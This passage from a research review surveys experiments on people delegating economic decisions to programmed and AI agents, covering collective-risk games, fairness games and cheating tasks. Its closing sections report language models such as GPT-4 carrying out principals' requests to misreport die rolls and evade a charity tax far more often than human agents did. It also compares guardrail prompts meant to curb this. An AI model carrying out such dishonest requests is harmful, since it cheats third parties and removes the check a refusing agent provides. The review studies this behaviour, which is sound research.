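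Successful mixed groups differed slightly from successful all-human groups. Their human members more often paid 4 from the third round on, and the groups collected more of the money early. In the failed groups, people increasingly paid nothing between rounds four and six.

After the game, the researchers asked participants whether the humans or the agents had contributed more. In the five failed groups, 12 of 15 people (80%) said the humans had, although the agents had given 0.33% more, a difference too small for anyone to notice. In the successful groups, 16 of 33 people (48%) said the humans had, although the agents had given about 8% more. Most participants couldn't identify which members were agents, so their answers probably reflect what they expected of machines more than what they had seen. The 15 people in the failed groups are also much weaker evidence than 15 independent answers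 would be, because the three people in each group had seen the same game.

Participants who had delegated also said whether they would use an agent or play themselves if they could take part again. Most preferred to play themselves, even though the success rate was higher with agents. People who had configured their agent were more willing to delegate again than those who had picked one. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that configuring an agent increases trust in it. That's plausible, but the question was hypothetical, and people may have found configuring more interesting than choosing a letter from a list.

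### Programming an agent at a 50% risk

Terrucha and colleagues ran a larger online experiment with 460 people in 115 groups of four. Players knew in advance that each unit was worth £0.10, which made an endowment worth £4. Participants either played for themselves or programmed an agent, and could contribute at either three levels (0, 2 or 4) or five (0, 1, 2, 3 or 4). Everyone had to pass a test on the instructions.

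Those who delegated filled in the rule table described in the first section, which was more elaborate than the five parameters used in 2022. The agent followed Strategy 1 until the common account reached a value the principal had chosen, between 0 and 120, and then switched to Strategy 2. Each strategy specified a response to every permitted contribution level, and the agent rounded the others' average contribution to the nearest level before responding. Including the opening contribution and the switch point, the table had eight settings with three contribution levels and 12 with five.

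| Condition in the 2025 experiment | Groups | Reached the target in the first game |
|---|---|---|
| Playing directly, three levels | 22 | 17 (77%) |
| Playing directly, five levels | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Delegating, three levels | 27 | about 20 (74%) |
| Delegating, five levels | 44 | about half |

With three levels, delegating groups collected an average of 91.78, above the target of 80 and significantly more than groups playing directly, but they were no more likely to succeed. With five levels, the two kinds of group contributed similar amounts, but groups playing directly succeeded far more often (*p* = 0.001).

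The number of contribution levels seems to matter most when people play for themselves. A player who wants to give less than 2 has to give nothing if there are three levels, which looks like free-riding, but can give 1 if there are five. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that a small contribution provokes others less than none does, so they keep contributing. This fits the finding that far fewer people playing for themselves were persistently low contributors when they had five levels. The success rates alone are weak evidence of an effect, because chance could easily account for the difference between 17 and 20 successes out of 22.

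Delegates contributed something in more rounds than direct players did, at both three and five levels. Contributions within a delegating group were also more unequal. To see where the inequality came from, the researchers sorted all 920 sequences of contributions, one per person per game, into four types by statistical similarity. Fair contributors paid about 2 throughout, high contributors paid more than 2, and low contributors paid less. Early contributors paid more than 2 at first and less than 2 later. Fair contributors were the most common type in every condition, making up 40% to 57% of the sequences. Early contributors were common among people playing directly but rare among delegates. Delegates who weren't fair contributors were mostly high or low contributors.

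These labels describe what the agents did in a particular group, and can mislead us about what the principals intended. Most delegates paid a nearly constant amount, yet only 16 of the 284 principals had programmed an agent to pay the same whatever happened. The other 94% had written rules that depended on the rest of the group. An agent that contributed little might therefore have had a principal who was willing to pay more, but under conditions that never arose.

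### Why an average on target isn't enough

Groups that delegated contributed more than groups whose members played directly, but succeeded no more often. Terrucha and colleagues explain this by distinguishing accuracy, which is how close groups come to the target on average, from precision, which is how little they vary around that average. Contributions varied much more among the groups that delegated.

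The target is a cliff edge. A group with 79 units in the account has paid almost the full price of safety and still faces the full risk, while a group with 95 has wasted 15 units. If totals scatter symmetrically around 80, the groups that overshoot can't make up for those that fall short, and about half of all groups fail. (The true share is a little lower, because a group that collects exactly 80 succeeds.)

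To do better, groups have to aim above the target. Suppose their totals follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With a target *T*, the chance of success is

Φ((μ − *T*) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It equals 0.9 when its argument is about 1.28, so a 90% success rate requires

μ = *T* + 1.28σ.

With four players and a target of 80, this gives the following figures.

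| Standard deviation of group totals | Average total needed for 90% success | Average contribution per member | Average left per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.4 | 21.6 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 92.8 | 23.2 | 16.8 |
| 15 | 99.2 | 24.8 | 15.2 |
| 20 | 105.6 | 26.4 | 13.6 |

The delegating groups with three levels averaged about 92, and roughly 20 of 27 succeeded. If their totals were approximately normally distributed, the standard deviation was about 18. With that much variation, they would have needed to average 103, or nearly 26 units each instead of 20, to succeed 90% of the time.

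Whether the extra payment is worthwhile depends on the risk. The next table shows the average amount each member ends up with when the standard deviation is 10, after allowing for the chance of losing everything.

| What the group does | 50% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 4 |
| Aims for exactly 80 | 14.5 | 10.1 |
| Aims for 92.8, to succeed 90% of the time | 15.7 | 14.9 |

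At a 90% risk, the margin of safety adds almost 5 units to each member's average earnings. At 50% it adds about 1, and members would still have done better on average by contributing nothing. A group that hits the target exactly only breaks even at that risk, and any scatter in its total leaves it worse off on average. Principals who cared about average earnings had little reason to build in a large margin. They might still have done so if they disliked gambling or cared about the group's success for its own sake.

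### What the agents could not do

People playing directly can adjust their contributions as the account grows. If it stands at 68 after nine rounds, four people can see that they need 12 more units to reach 80 and pay 3 each, or 4 each if the game allows only three contribution levels. They can still reach the target in the last round as long as the account holds at least 64 by then and everyone has enough money left. This is probably why their totals clustered so closely around 80.

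The agents in the 2025 experiment could not do this, more because of the delegation interface than because of delegation itself. Their rules didn't depend on the round number. An account of 60 is ahead of schedule after five rounds and behind after nine, but an agent with these settings would treat the two cases alike if the others had just paid the same amount. The switch to Strategy 2 couldn't be used to respond to a shortfall either, because it took effect when the account rose to a chosen value, which a group that was falling behind might never reach. One more setting, such as "pay 4 in the last two rounds if the account is short", might have removed much of the scatter.

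The rounding also had odd effects. For example, if three agents open with 2 and then match the average of the other members, while a fourth never pays, each matching agent sees contributions of 2, 2 and 0, an average of 1.33. With three levels, this rounds to 2, so the matching agents keep paying 2 and the group ends with 60. With five levels, it rounds to 1, so they drop to 1 and stay there, and the group ends with 33. A finer scale lets people express mild reluctance, but it also lets agents respond to small shortfalls. This could have contributed to the lower success rate of delegates with five levels than with three, although the difference was not statistically significant.

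Tom Lenaerts, who led the research, said in the Vrije Universiteit Brussel statement *How Artificial Delegates Can Help Us Act More Socially* (2025) that the agents have trouble with unexpected circumstances and last-minute decisions. That fairly describes these agents, but software that could read the account and the round number would not have this trouble.

### A second game that nobody expected

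After the first game, Terrucha and colleagues surprised the participants with another in the same groups. Everyone saw how much each member had earned and whether the group had succeeded. Those who had delegated also saw how the other members had programmed their agents, and could reprogram their own.

Among people playing directly, groups that failed in the first game contributed less in the second than groups that had succeeded, and were less likely to reach the target. Terrucha and colleagues read this as a sign of grudges or feelings of betrayal. But only seven of these groups had failed, five of them in the condition with three levels. Giving up also wasn't costly at a 50% risk, so some people may have decided to take the gamble, while others may have been angry with a free-rider.

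Delegating groups showed no such collapse. Members of failed groups raised their contributions, while members of successful groups lowered them, and earlier failure did not significantly predict later failure. The researchers conclude that delegating groups fail by mistake, not on purpose, and that principals then correct the mistake.

Regression to the mean may explain part of this. The agents follow fixed rules, so four unchanged agents would have produced the same total again, and any change must come from reprogramming. But if principals had filled in the tables again with new errors unrelated to the old ones, groups that had fallen short would on average have risen and groups that had overshot would have dropped back, even if nobody had learned anything.

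The average total gives better evidence of deliberate correction, because new errors alone would not change it. With three levels it fell from 91.78 to 79.85, almost exactly the target, so the principals seem to have noticed that they were overpaying. But lowering the average this far was a mistake unless the totals also became less variable, because it removed the groups' margin of safety. If the standard deviation stayed at around 18, the drop would have cut the success rate from about three-quarters to about a half.

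### Why the two experiments disagree about success

Delegating groups succeeded 87% of the time in 2022 but only 59% in 2025, while the success rate of people playing directly rose from 67% to 84%. An explanation has to account for both changes.

Group size could explain the improvement in direct play, since each person has fewer others to keep track of in a group of four than in a group of six. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that it could also explain part of the decline among delegates. An agent responds to the group's combined contribution however many members there are, so delegating saves people more effort in a large group than in a small one. Independent errors also cancel out more in larger groups. If each member's total varies by a standard deviation of 9, four members must contribute about 5.8 extra units each for a 90% success rate, and six must contribute about 4.7. That difference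 is too small to explain the rise from 59% to 87%.

The lower risk may have had a larger effect, because it removed the financial reason for a margin of safety. But it can't explain why direct players did so well, since they also had less to gain from success. Of these differences, the 2025 experiment varied only the number of contribution levels, which accounts for much of the apparent conflict. With three levels, as in 2022, delegating and direct groups succeeded about equally often. The gaps of minus 3 percentage points in 49 groups and plus 20 points in 35 groups are both uncertain enough to be compatible with the same underlying effect. The clear reversal appears only with five levels.

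The agents differed too. In 2022, the ready-made agents stopped paying once the account reached the target, so a principal could pick a generous agent without fear of wasting much. In 2025, an agent stopped at the target only if its principal had set the switch to 80 and filled Strategy 2 with zeros. The average of 92 suggests that many principals had not done this. Choosing one of five agents is also easier than filling in eight or 12 settings, particularly online, where nobody is there to answer questions. No experiment has yet varied risk, group size or the design of the agent while holding the rest constant, so we can't say how much each one matters.

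### Explaining how people delegate

Both research teams propose that delegates act as commitment devices. Delegation stopped principals from changing their own minds during play. They could not retaliate in anger, for instance, unless they had programmed the retaliation in advance. This differs from commitment in Schelling's sense, where others see a fixed instruction and adjust to it, because participants did not know one another's instructions when they wrote their own. Commitment of this kind fits the steady contributions within each game, but it fits less well with the second game, when principals were free to withdraw and those in failed groups contributed more instead.

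Terrucha and colleagues raise the possibility that people simply decide more calmly when they decide in advance, drawing on a distinction in psychology between "cold" choices and "hot" reactions to what others have just done. If they are right, the artificial agent itself makes no difference, and people who wrote down binding responses on paper beforehand should cooperate just as much. Neither experiment included such a group, but Celso de Melo and colleagues made that comparison in the two-player experiments covered in the next section.

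Principals might also forgive a low contribution because they take it for a programming error. People in the mixed groups didn't seem very forgiving of agents in their answers, but they were judging agents that belonged to nobody present. In the 2025 experiment, delegating participants had more reason to forgive, because they could look at the other members' settings and see that a low contributor had been willing to contribute more under other conditions. Direct players had no comparable information about each other's intentions. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, cooperative players who could communicate were less likely to give up as the shortfall grew. The resilience of delegating groups may therefore come from what their members learned about each other rather than from delegation. An experiment that hid the settings from half the delegating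 groups could settle this.

Unlike these ideas, the inability to adjust during play explains why delegates scatter so widely around the target. It also explains why so few delegates were early contributors, since people who pay a lot at first and then ease off do so in response to a growing account. If this explanation is right, totals should cluster more closely when principals can revise their agents halfway through, or when the agents can take the round number into account. Nobody has tested this in the collective-risk dilemma.

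More recent results cast doubt on whether delegation generally increases cooperation. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026), an announcement from a German research centre, describes early findings by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis from a preregistered programme designed for 3,200 participants. People gave more through an AI agent in the dictator game, where one person divides money with a passive recipient. But delegation reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, players do best if they all cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone loses out, much as in a group trying to reach a target. The drop in cooperation there is the hardest to explain with the theories above, because commitment and calm deliberation should both have helped.

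The same participants were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money. This may change how the answers from 2022 should be interpreted. A principal whose always-4 agent made up for others' smaller contributions belonged to a successful group, but had good reason to want to play in person next time.

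## Experiments on cooperation through programmed agents and human representatives

*Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) uses a series of two-player games to test whether delegation changes behaviour because of the agent or only because people decide in advance.

### Dividing money through an agent

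In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of a sum to a responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. The impunity game is the same except that the proposer keeps their share even if the responder refuses. De Melo and colleagues recruited participants online and gave the proposer 20 tickets for a $30 lottery. Some participants decided directly, while others told a computer agent exactly what to do. The other player was always a script, although participants believed it was another person or another person's agent.

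The table also covers a third experiment, on stating decisions in advance, and a fourth, on negotiation. Its last column gives the share of the variation in behaviour explained by the way of deciding.

| Experiment | People | Measure | Through an agent | Directly | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposers | 197 | Tickets offered, out of 20 | 7.22 | 6.39 | 2% |
| 2. Responders | 198 | Accepted an offer of 2 or 3 tickets | 39% | 62% | 9% |
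| 3. Responders, with a group deciding in advance | 300 | Accepted an offer of 2 or 3 tickets | 45% | 60% | 3% |
| 4. Negotiators | 96 | Reached an agreement | 23% | 44% | 5% |

Programming an agent made people slightly more generous as proposers and much more demanding as responders. The effect on offers was only just significant (*p* = 0.043). The effect on refusals was stronger and held even in the impunity game, where a responder who turns down a low offer gives up tickets without punishing anyone.

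De Melo and colleagues treat both changes as greater fairness, since a fair person offers an even split and rejects a very uneven one. But the changes have opposite effects on the players' combined earnings. A generous offer is more likely to be accepted, while every refusal in the ultimatum game leaves both players with none of the 20 tickets.

People instructed their agents to retaliate by refusing, and did so more often than people retaliated in person. This bears on the suggestion from the collective-risk experiments that delegation helps because it stops people from retaliating. De Melo and colleagues cite a related finding by Azaria, Richardson and Rosenfeld, who saw slightly more revenge through programmed agents in a game about trust.

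Proposers also offered less to an agent acting for a human responder (6.34 tickets) than to a human responder directly (7.27). This 0.93-ticket drop is slightly larger than the 0.83-ticket increase when the proposer delegates. If the two effects add up, offers between two agents would be about the same as offers between two people. Researchers call the general tendency to cooperate less with machines the machine penalty. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), the penalty disappeared for language-model agents that acted fairly, but not for selfish or altruistic ones.

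### The same plan without a machine

Economists often use the strategy method, asking people to state in advance what they would do in every situation a game might present and then carrying out the answer that applies. A responder, for instance, marks "accept" or "reject" beside each possible offer from 0 to 20 before the real offer arrives. Filling in such a list is almost the same task as programming a simple agent. In the third experiment, one group filled in the list for an agent, another filled it in for themselves, and a third responded only after receiving the offer.

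The two groups that used lists accepted low offers at nearly the same rate, 45% with an agent and 46% without, compared with 60% among people who answered directly. The agent therefore doesn't seem to be necessary for the lower acceptance rate. However, with about 100 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference between the two list groups runs from roughly 12 percentage points lower with an agent to 10 points higher. The agent could have added or removed a good part of the 15-point effect without the experiment detecting it.

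De Melo and colleagues suggest that people who consider all the cases together look for a consistent rule, and that a social norm such as fairness provides one. This makes sense for responders, who had 21 possible offers to compare, but less so for proposers, who only specified the offer their agent should make. The proposers' extra generosity may have been due to chance; if not, it needs another explanation.

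Earlier research on the strategy method, which de Melo and colleagues review, is mostly consistent with their result. A meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues found that in the ultimatum game the method raises offers and makes people more likely to refuse unfair ones. Blount and Bazerman found a stronger concern for fairness when they asked about offers one at a time instead of showing them all at once. But Brandts and Charness found that the method made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or in chicken (also called the snowdrift game). Those games are closer to the dilemma of a shared battery than the ultimatum game is. Planning ahead may therefore affect how people divide money more reliably than whether they cooperate.

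If the benefit comes from thinking through the cases, an agent that learned its owner's preferences from past behaviour wouldn't provide it, because the owner would never have to do that thinking.

### Programming a car

The same team did find more cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with four players. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch asked participants to imagine travelling by car. When the car stopped, they could turn on the air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off to help the environment. According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, half of the 96 participants in the first experiment decided in the moment and half programmed the car in advance. They played ten rounds, deciding simultaneously and without communicating. Those who programmed the car left the air conditioning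 off more often, regardless of how selfish or selfless they had said they were.

Larger experiments followed, with 1,225 participants in all, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). De Melo and colleagues propose that programming makes the immediate reward less salient, so that someone setting a rule beforehand finds it easier to weigh comfort against the shared harm than someone sitting in a hot car, who is thinking about cooling down. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that the second experiment supported this: short-term rewards mattered less to people who programmed, and they cooperated more as a result. This could also explain how the 2018 proposers behaved, since they decided ahead of time too, although they had no set of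 cases to compare. Nobody in the car experiments was hot, so the difference might be larger on a real summer's day, or passengers might override the program.

In another experiment, participants could change their minds at any time, and those who programmed an agent still cooperated more. This suggests that delegation doesn't work only by committing people to their choices, though commitment may still play some role, because people often leave a setting alone once they have chosen it. The effect appeared whether the other players cooperated or competed.

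The early results that Terrucha and Köbis announced in 2026 are consistent with the generosity of the 2018 proposers but not with the car experiments, since delegation reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma they used. The story attached to a game may matter, because a choice about air conditioning and the environment suggests a norm to anyone who thinks about it. Without such a story, people who plan ahead might think mainly about protecting themselves.

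The effect can also depend on how much of the decision the machine takes over. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (2023), 150 pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles that could get in each other's way. Automatic braking made drivers more willing to give way. Automatic steering, which took over the manoeuvre, kept them from developing the habit of giving way in turn.

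### Agents written for trading

In the fourth experiment of 2018, participants played a seller of mobile phones negotiating price, warranty and financing. Those who used an agent trained it by answering 21 example offers, three for each of seven rounds. The buyer was a script that never offered more than 140 of the 760 points the seller could earn. People using agents reached an agreement about half as often as people bargaining directly, and their final demands averaged 484 points, compared with 307.

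De Melo and colleagues again interpret this behavior as a refusal to accept unfairness. But participants didn't know what each term was worth to the buyer, so they couldn't work out what an even split would be. A seller who just wanted more money would have behaved the same way. An observer could describe these agents as either fair or greedy, which explains some of the apparent conflict with older studies that found selfish agents.

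*The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making* (Grosz, Kraus and colleagues, 2004) is the best documented of those studies. In its game, four players move pieces across a board of coloured squares towards a goal. Entering a square costs a chip of the same colour, so players must get any colours they lack from someone else. They can agree to swap chips, but the agreement isn't binding, and both sides send their chips at the same time. Computer science students played the game in person, and other students from the same university wrote agents for it. The researchers also built agents, including a type that never gave chips away and a type that nearly always did. On one board every player needed help, while on the other one player could reach the goal alone and the other three needed a chip from that player.

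| Group of four | All need help: reached the goal | All need help: average score | One self-sufficient: reached the goal | One self-sufficient: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.53 | 161 | 2.41 | 142 |
| Agents written by students | 1.2 | 95 | 1.1 | 70 |
| Agents that never give | 0 | 36 | 1 | 72 |
| Agents that give freely | 4 | 237 | 4 | 223 |

The students' agents did far worse than people. The clearest reason is that 81% of the agents in the self-sufficient position stayed out of trading altogether, compared with 11% of people.

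This doesn't necessarily mean that the designers were selfish. They had mostly aimed to reach the goal with as many chips as possible, even when their scoring rule also rewarded the success of others. A team could easily have written an agent that sat idle when it needed nothing because they hadn't considered that case, whatever they would have done in person. Overall, the agents sent about as many chips as people did, but often not the ones that would have helped. Holding back didn't serve their owners well either. On the board where everyone needed help, a student-written agent placed with three generous ones averaged 151 points, while its partners averaged 193.

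The comparison has other weaknesses. Only 11 of the 23 teams produced a usable agent. Each group of agents consisted of four copies of the same program, so all four shared any flaw. Grosz and colleagues call the result preliminary.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite two more studies as evidence that people design selfish agents. In *The development of the strategic behavior of peer designed agents*, Manistersky, Lin and Kraus had people write agents for two-party trades, again with agreements that nobody could enforce. *Can Agent Development Affect Developer's Strategy?* (Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon, 2014) can't show selfishness, because its game has only one player.

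In that game, the player clicks on one of three doors to collect rewards, and unused doors shrink and eventually vanish. All three give the same average reward, so switching wastes clicks, but people keep switching to hold their options open. Writing an agent first improved students' play. Once the clicks counted, 65% of the students who had written an agent never switched, compared with 32% of those who had only played. The agents did about as well as the students who wrote them did afterwards.

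Describing a strategy in words had no such effect when Elmalech and colleagues tried it with 100 people recruited online. *Agent development as a strategy shaper* (2016) attributes the improvement to designing and programming the agent, not to putting a strategy into words. In the third experiment of de Melo and colleagues, a list worked as well as an agent. The two findings may not conflict, because people filling in a list have to answer every case, while people writing a description can skip the awkward ones. Most of the people who wrote descriptions were also not programmers, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

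The form of the instructions could explain much of the disagreement between the fairness experiments and the trading studies. A responder's list has a box for every offer, including the unfair ones, so the principal has to decide how to treat the other player. An agent programmed from scratch helps only if its designer writes a rule for helping. Enforcement probably matters as well. An accepted offer in the ultimatum game always goes through, but a trader who sends a chip first may get nothing back, and a designer who can't step in later has good reason to make the agent cautious. By this reasoning, the rule tables of the collective-risk experiments should have encouraged consideration for the group, because they required a response to every level of contribution by others.

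### Human representatives

Delegating to a person can also help a group reach a threshold. Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani (2020), in *Delegation and Coordination with Multiple Threshold Public Goods*, studied donors choosing among several projects that each needed a minimum amount of money. If donors spread their gifts too thinly, every project could fail. They could instead give the money to an intermediary who chose where to send it. This raised the success rate and the donors' earnings, but only when the rules required the intermediary to fund projects that benefited the group. Without that requirement, outcomes were worse with an intermediary than without one.

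The intermediary makes one decision for all donors, like a single system running a whole building's battery, so the donors can't back different projects. Agents that each serve one member of a group can't coordinate this way, so the result gives little support to the idea that personal delegates improve cooperation.

Other effects carry over between human and artificial delegates. De Melo and colleagues note that people show less regard for someone who acts through either kind. Principals may not show the same added generosity when their delegates are human. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe dictator games in which people chose the human representatives who would give least, partly to escape blame. However, those principals chose a person who would make their own decisions instead of specifying a plan, and de Melo and colleagues leave open whether giving exact instructions to a human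 would work like programming a machine.

Selfish representatives can help a group reach its target. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), representatives played the collective-risk dilemma for their groups, which could re-elect them or vote them out after each game. Voters favoured selfish representatives, who consistently contributed less than their share, and fairer players eventually made up almost all of the shortfall. Everyone gained from reaching the target, but the extortionate representatives and their groups gained most.

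In the six-player game with a 90% risk, a player who will clearly never pay has the same advantage as Schelling's buyer, because the other five do better to cover for one free-rider than to let the group fail. Covering for two such players would be harder, since the remaining four would each have to pay 30 of their 40 units.

The voters could judge representatives by their results, whereas participants in the 2022 experiment chose an agent once, before seeing any results. If they had chosen repeatedly based on past earnings, the agent that never pays would have looked best in every successful group that included it, because its principal kept all 40 units.

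## Experiments on how people instruct agents and what the instructions leave out

Whether a delegate takes other people into account seems to depend a good deal on whether its principal had to write a rule about them. Consideration for others can be lost at any of several stages between what the principal wants and what the delegate does.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Example with the shared battery |
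|---|---|---|
| What the principal wants | The principal hasn't settled how much other people's losses matter | A tenant has never thought about how cold a flat they would accept to spare the neighbours |
| What the interface lets them express | Some wishes have no setting | The app has a control for temperature but none for the shared reserve |
| What they choose to express | They leave out what seems obvious, tedious or embarrassing | The tenant asks for a warm flat and a low bill |
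| How the agent reads it | The agent fills the gaps in its own way | It draws on the battery first because that costs the tenant least |
| What the agent does when others respond | A sensible instruction turns out badly in company | Every delegate draws at once, and none has a rule for a falling reserve |

The fullest evidence is about what people choose to express, and it comes from experiments on cheating.

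### Four ways of reporting a die roll

Köbis and colleagues ran 13 experiments, with over 8,000 participants according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported them, earning one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

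In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a program do it. Those who delegated wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls, chose one of three sets of examples, or set a dial with seven positions between accuracy and profit. In the second experiment, with 801 people, delegation was optional, and about half delegated, whichever interface they had. The table gives the approximate share who were completely honest, with 95% intervals. The delegation figures for the second experiment include only those who chose to delegate.

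| Way of reporting | Honest | Interval, compulsory delegation | Interval, optional delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Explicit rules | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Chosen examples | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Goal dial | 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

The differences are large and appeared in both experiments, but the scoring exaggerates how dishonest the dial made people. Only one of the dial's seven positions counts as honest, so people choosing at random would be scored as honest about 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. Someone who moved the dial one notch towards profit also counts as a cheat, though that may have added only about four cents.

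The participants weren't choosing at random, though. Between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial set it to maximum profit, compared with one in six by chance. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

### Does deniability explain the cheating?

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. People like to see themselves as honest, so they are reluctant to cheat even when nobody will punish them. A principal who sets a dial to "maximize profit" has not told the machine to lie, and can treat the lie as the machine's way of reaching the goal. Writing "if the die shows 1, report 6" removes that excuse, so the researchers expected people who wrote rules to be about as honest as people who reported in person.

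Honesty fell by 20 percentage points with explicit rules, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Deniability, as they define it, can't explain this drop, because the rule table lists every lie.

One possible reason is that people who delegate have to lie fewer times. Eight of the ten rolls were below six, so someone cheating as much as possible in person had to enter eight false reports, each while looking at the true roll. Someone writing rules had to enter five false numbers before seeing any roll, and someone using the examples or the dial made a single choice. This could explain part of the overall decline in honesty, but it doesn't explain why the dial produced so much more cheating than the examples. The dial's mild settings may have contributed to that difference, since they let people cheat a little. People may also have taken its label to mean that maximising profit was a legitimate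 aim.

Unlike de Melo and colleagues, Köbis and colleagues had no comparison group that filled in the same table as a binding plan for themselves, so we can't tell from their results how much the machine itself mattered.

The researchers' questions about guilt and responsibility didn't settle the matter either, because the answers had no clear interpretation. The principals who used examples also knew roughly what they were asking for. When the researchers showed the three sets to other people, the most common guesses about what the machine would do were correct. If deniability was a factor, it came from not having to put the request into words rather than from real uncertainty about the result.

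*Who delegates?* (Gawn and Innes, 2019) compared two games about dividing money, only one of which let people reach the selfish outcome through a delegate. Nearly everyone who used the delegate would otherwise have been generous, while selfish players tended to prefer acting directly, as one would expect if delegation mainly helps people who mind looking selfish. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants let ChatGPT decide for them about 40% of the time, and more often when the other player wouldn't know. They may have been trying to hide their use of ChatGPT from the other player rather than hide their motives from themselves.

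So deniability probably explains some of the extra cheating with examples and the dial, but these experiments can't say how much.

### Requests in ordinary language

Written instructions can be as exact as a rule table or as vague as a dial setting. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people report die rolls themselves and also write instructions for a human agent and a chatbot to report them. The participants then stated which reports they had wanted the agents to make. Judged by those statements, about 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, the same as with explicit rules and far below the 85% with the dial.

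This fits poorly with the deniability account, because participants could have written "do as well as you can for me". Perhaps people accept a vague dishonest option when an interface offers it but rarely write one themselves. The comparison is confounded, however, because these participants also reported in person, which may have reminded them of their own standards.

Independent readers thought that 40% of the instructions asked for cheating. Either many honest principals wrote something that sounded dishonest, or some principals understated what they wanted. Either way, an agent that has only the text can't be sure of the intention behind it.

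The principals asked for no more cheating from the chatbot than from a person. Another 975 people carried out the instructions and could earn five cents for every report that matched what the principal had wanted. When the principal wanted full cheating, 42% of the human agents complied, compared with 93% for the language model, GPT-4. Both almost always complied with requests for honesty. The gap in compliance with cheating requests remained when people received the instructions meant for the machine and GPT-4 received those meant for people.

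A human agent who refuses to cheat frustrates the principal but protects the people the cheating would have harmed. If people once had to work through other people, some of their worst requests would have failed because the agent refused. Giving the same requests to a compliant machine removes that protection, even if nobody asks for anything worse than before.

### When cheating costs somebody

The die-roll task takes money only from the researchers' budget, so Köbis and colleagues repeated the language experiments with a tax-reporting task. Participants earned income by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared it, directly or through an agent. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross, which participants, on average, strongly supported.

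Principals intended to declare slightly less of their income through a machine (82.9%) than through a person (85.0%). The difference between the human and machine agents was again much larger.

| What agents did when the principal wanted to declare nothing | Human agents | Machine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Declared everything | 35% | 35% |
| Declared part | 39% | 4% |
| Declared nothing | 26% | 61% |

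Human and machine agents were equally likely to declare all of the income. When human agents didn't, they often compromised by declaring part of it, which machine agents hardly ever did. A group whose members all make extreme requests would probably do better with delegates who compromise.

In the tax task, the researchers also had to exclude 257 of the 952 participants left after removing suspected bots (27%) because their instructions made no sense. Most had misunderstood the job. Some, for example, asked the agent to apply the tax or change the tax rate. The exclusions were reasonable, since other people had to carry out the instructions, but outside an experiment an agent given such instructions would still act in some way.

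Adding a charity makes the task more like a shared fund, but important differences remain. Hiding a dollar of income gains the participant 35 cents and costs the Red Cross 35 cents, so the total stays the same. In the ten-person public goods game from the first section, keeping a token gains its owner 0.7 and costs the other nine members 2.7 in total. Taxpayers also lose nothing when other participants evade, and they have no reason to evade because others might. Köbis and colleagues point out that their tasks have no social component.

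Lying also breaks a clear rule, while drawing heavily on a shared battery may not. An agent can check whether a reported die roll is false, but to judge whether a tenant is taking too much, it has to know how much is left and what the neighbours need. A model trained to refuse dishonest requests might still carry out a greedy one, because nothing in it is false. But people may feel worse about taking from neighbours than from a research budget, and so ask for less. We therefore can't infer from the die-roll results how often people would instruct a delegate to free-ride.

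### Guardrails, and models newer than these

All the language models in these tests are now old. Köbis and colleagues used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and compared them in December 2024 and January 2025. When asked to cheat fully on the die rolls, Llama complied 79% of the time and the other three 98%.

The researchers then added one of three warnings: a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity, a specific reminder that misreporting rolls is dishonest, or an outright ban on misreporting. They put it either in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a provider writes and users don't see) or at the end of the principal's request. GPT-4 became mostly honest with every version, but the three newer models did so only with the outright ban at the end of the request. That ban also worked best in the tax task, where the specific reminder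 in the system prompt had no detectable effect.

This is a problem for anyone designing a delegate, because a principal who wants to cheat won't add the ban. A company could add it automatically, but it would need a separate ban for each kind of misconduct. For a shared resource, it would first have to decide what counts as misconduct.

Nobody seems to have rerun these tests on 2026 models, but related work suggests that current models differ widely. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models for misleading arguments, and two refused often while two rarely did. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 47.3% of the requests and labelled nearly all the misleading arguments it did write. Labels help people reading an argument but are little use when the output is an action, such as drawing power from a battery.

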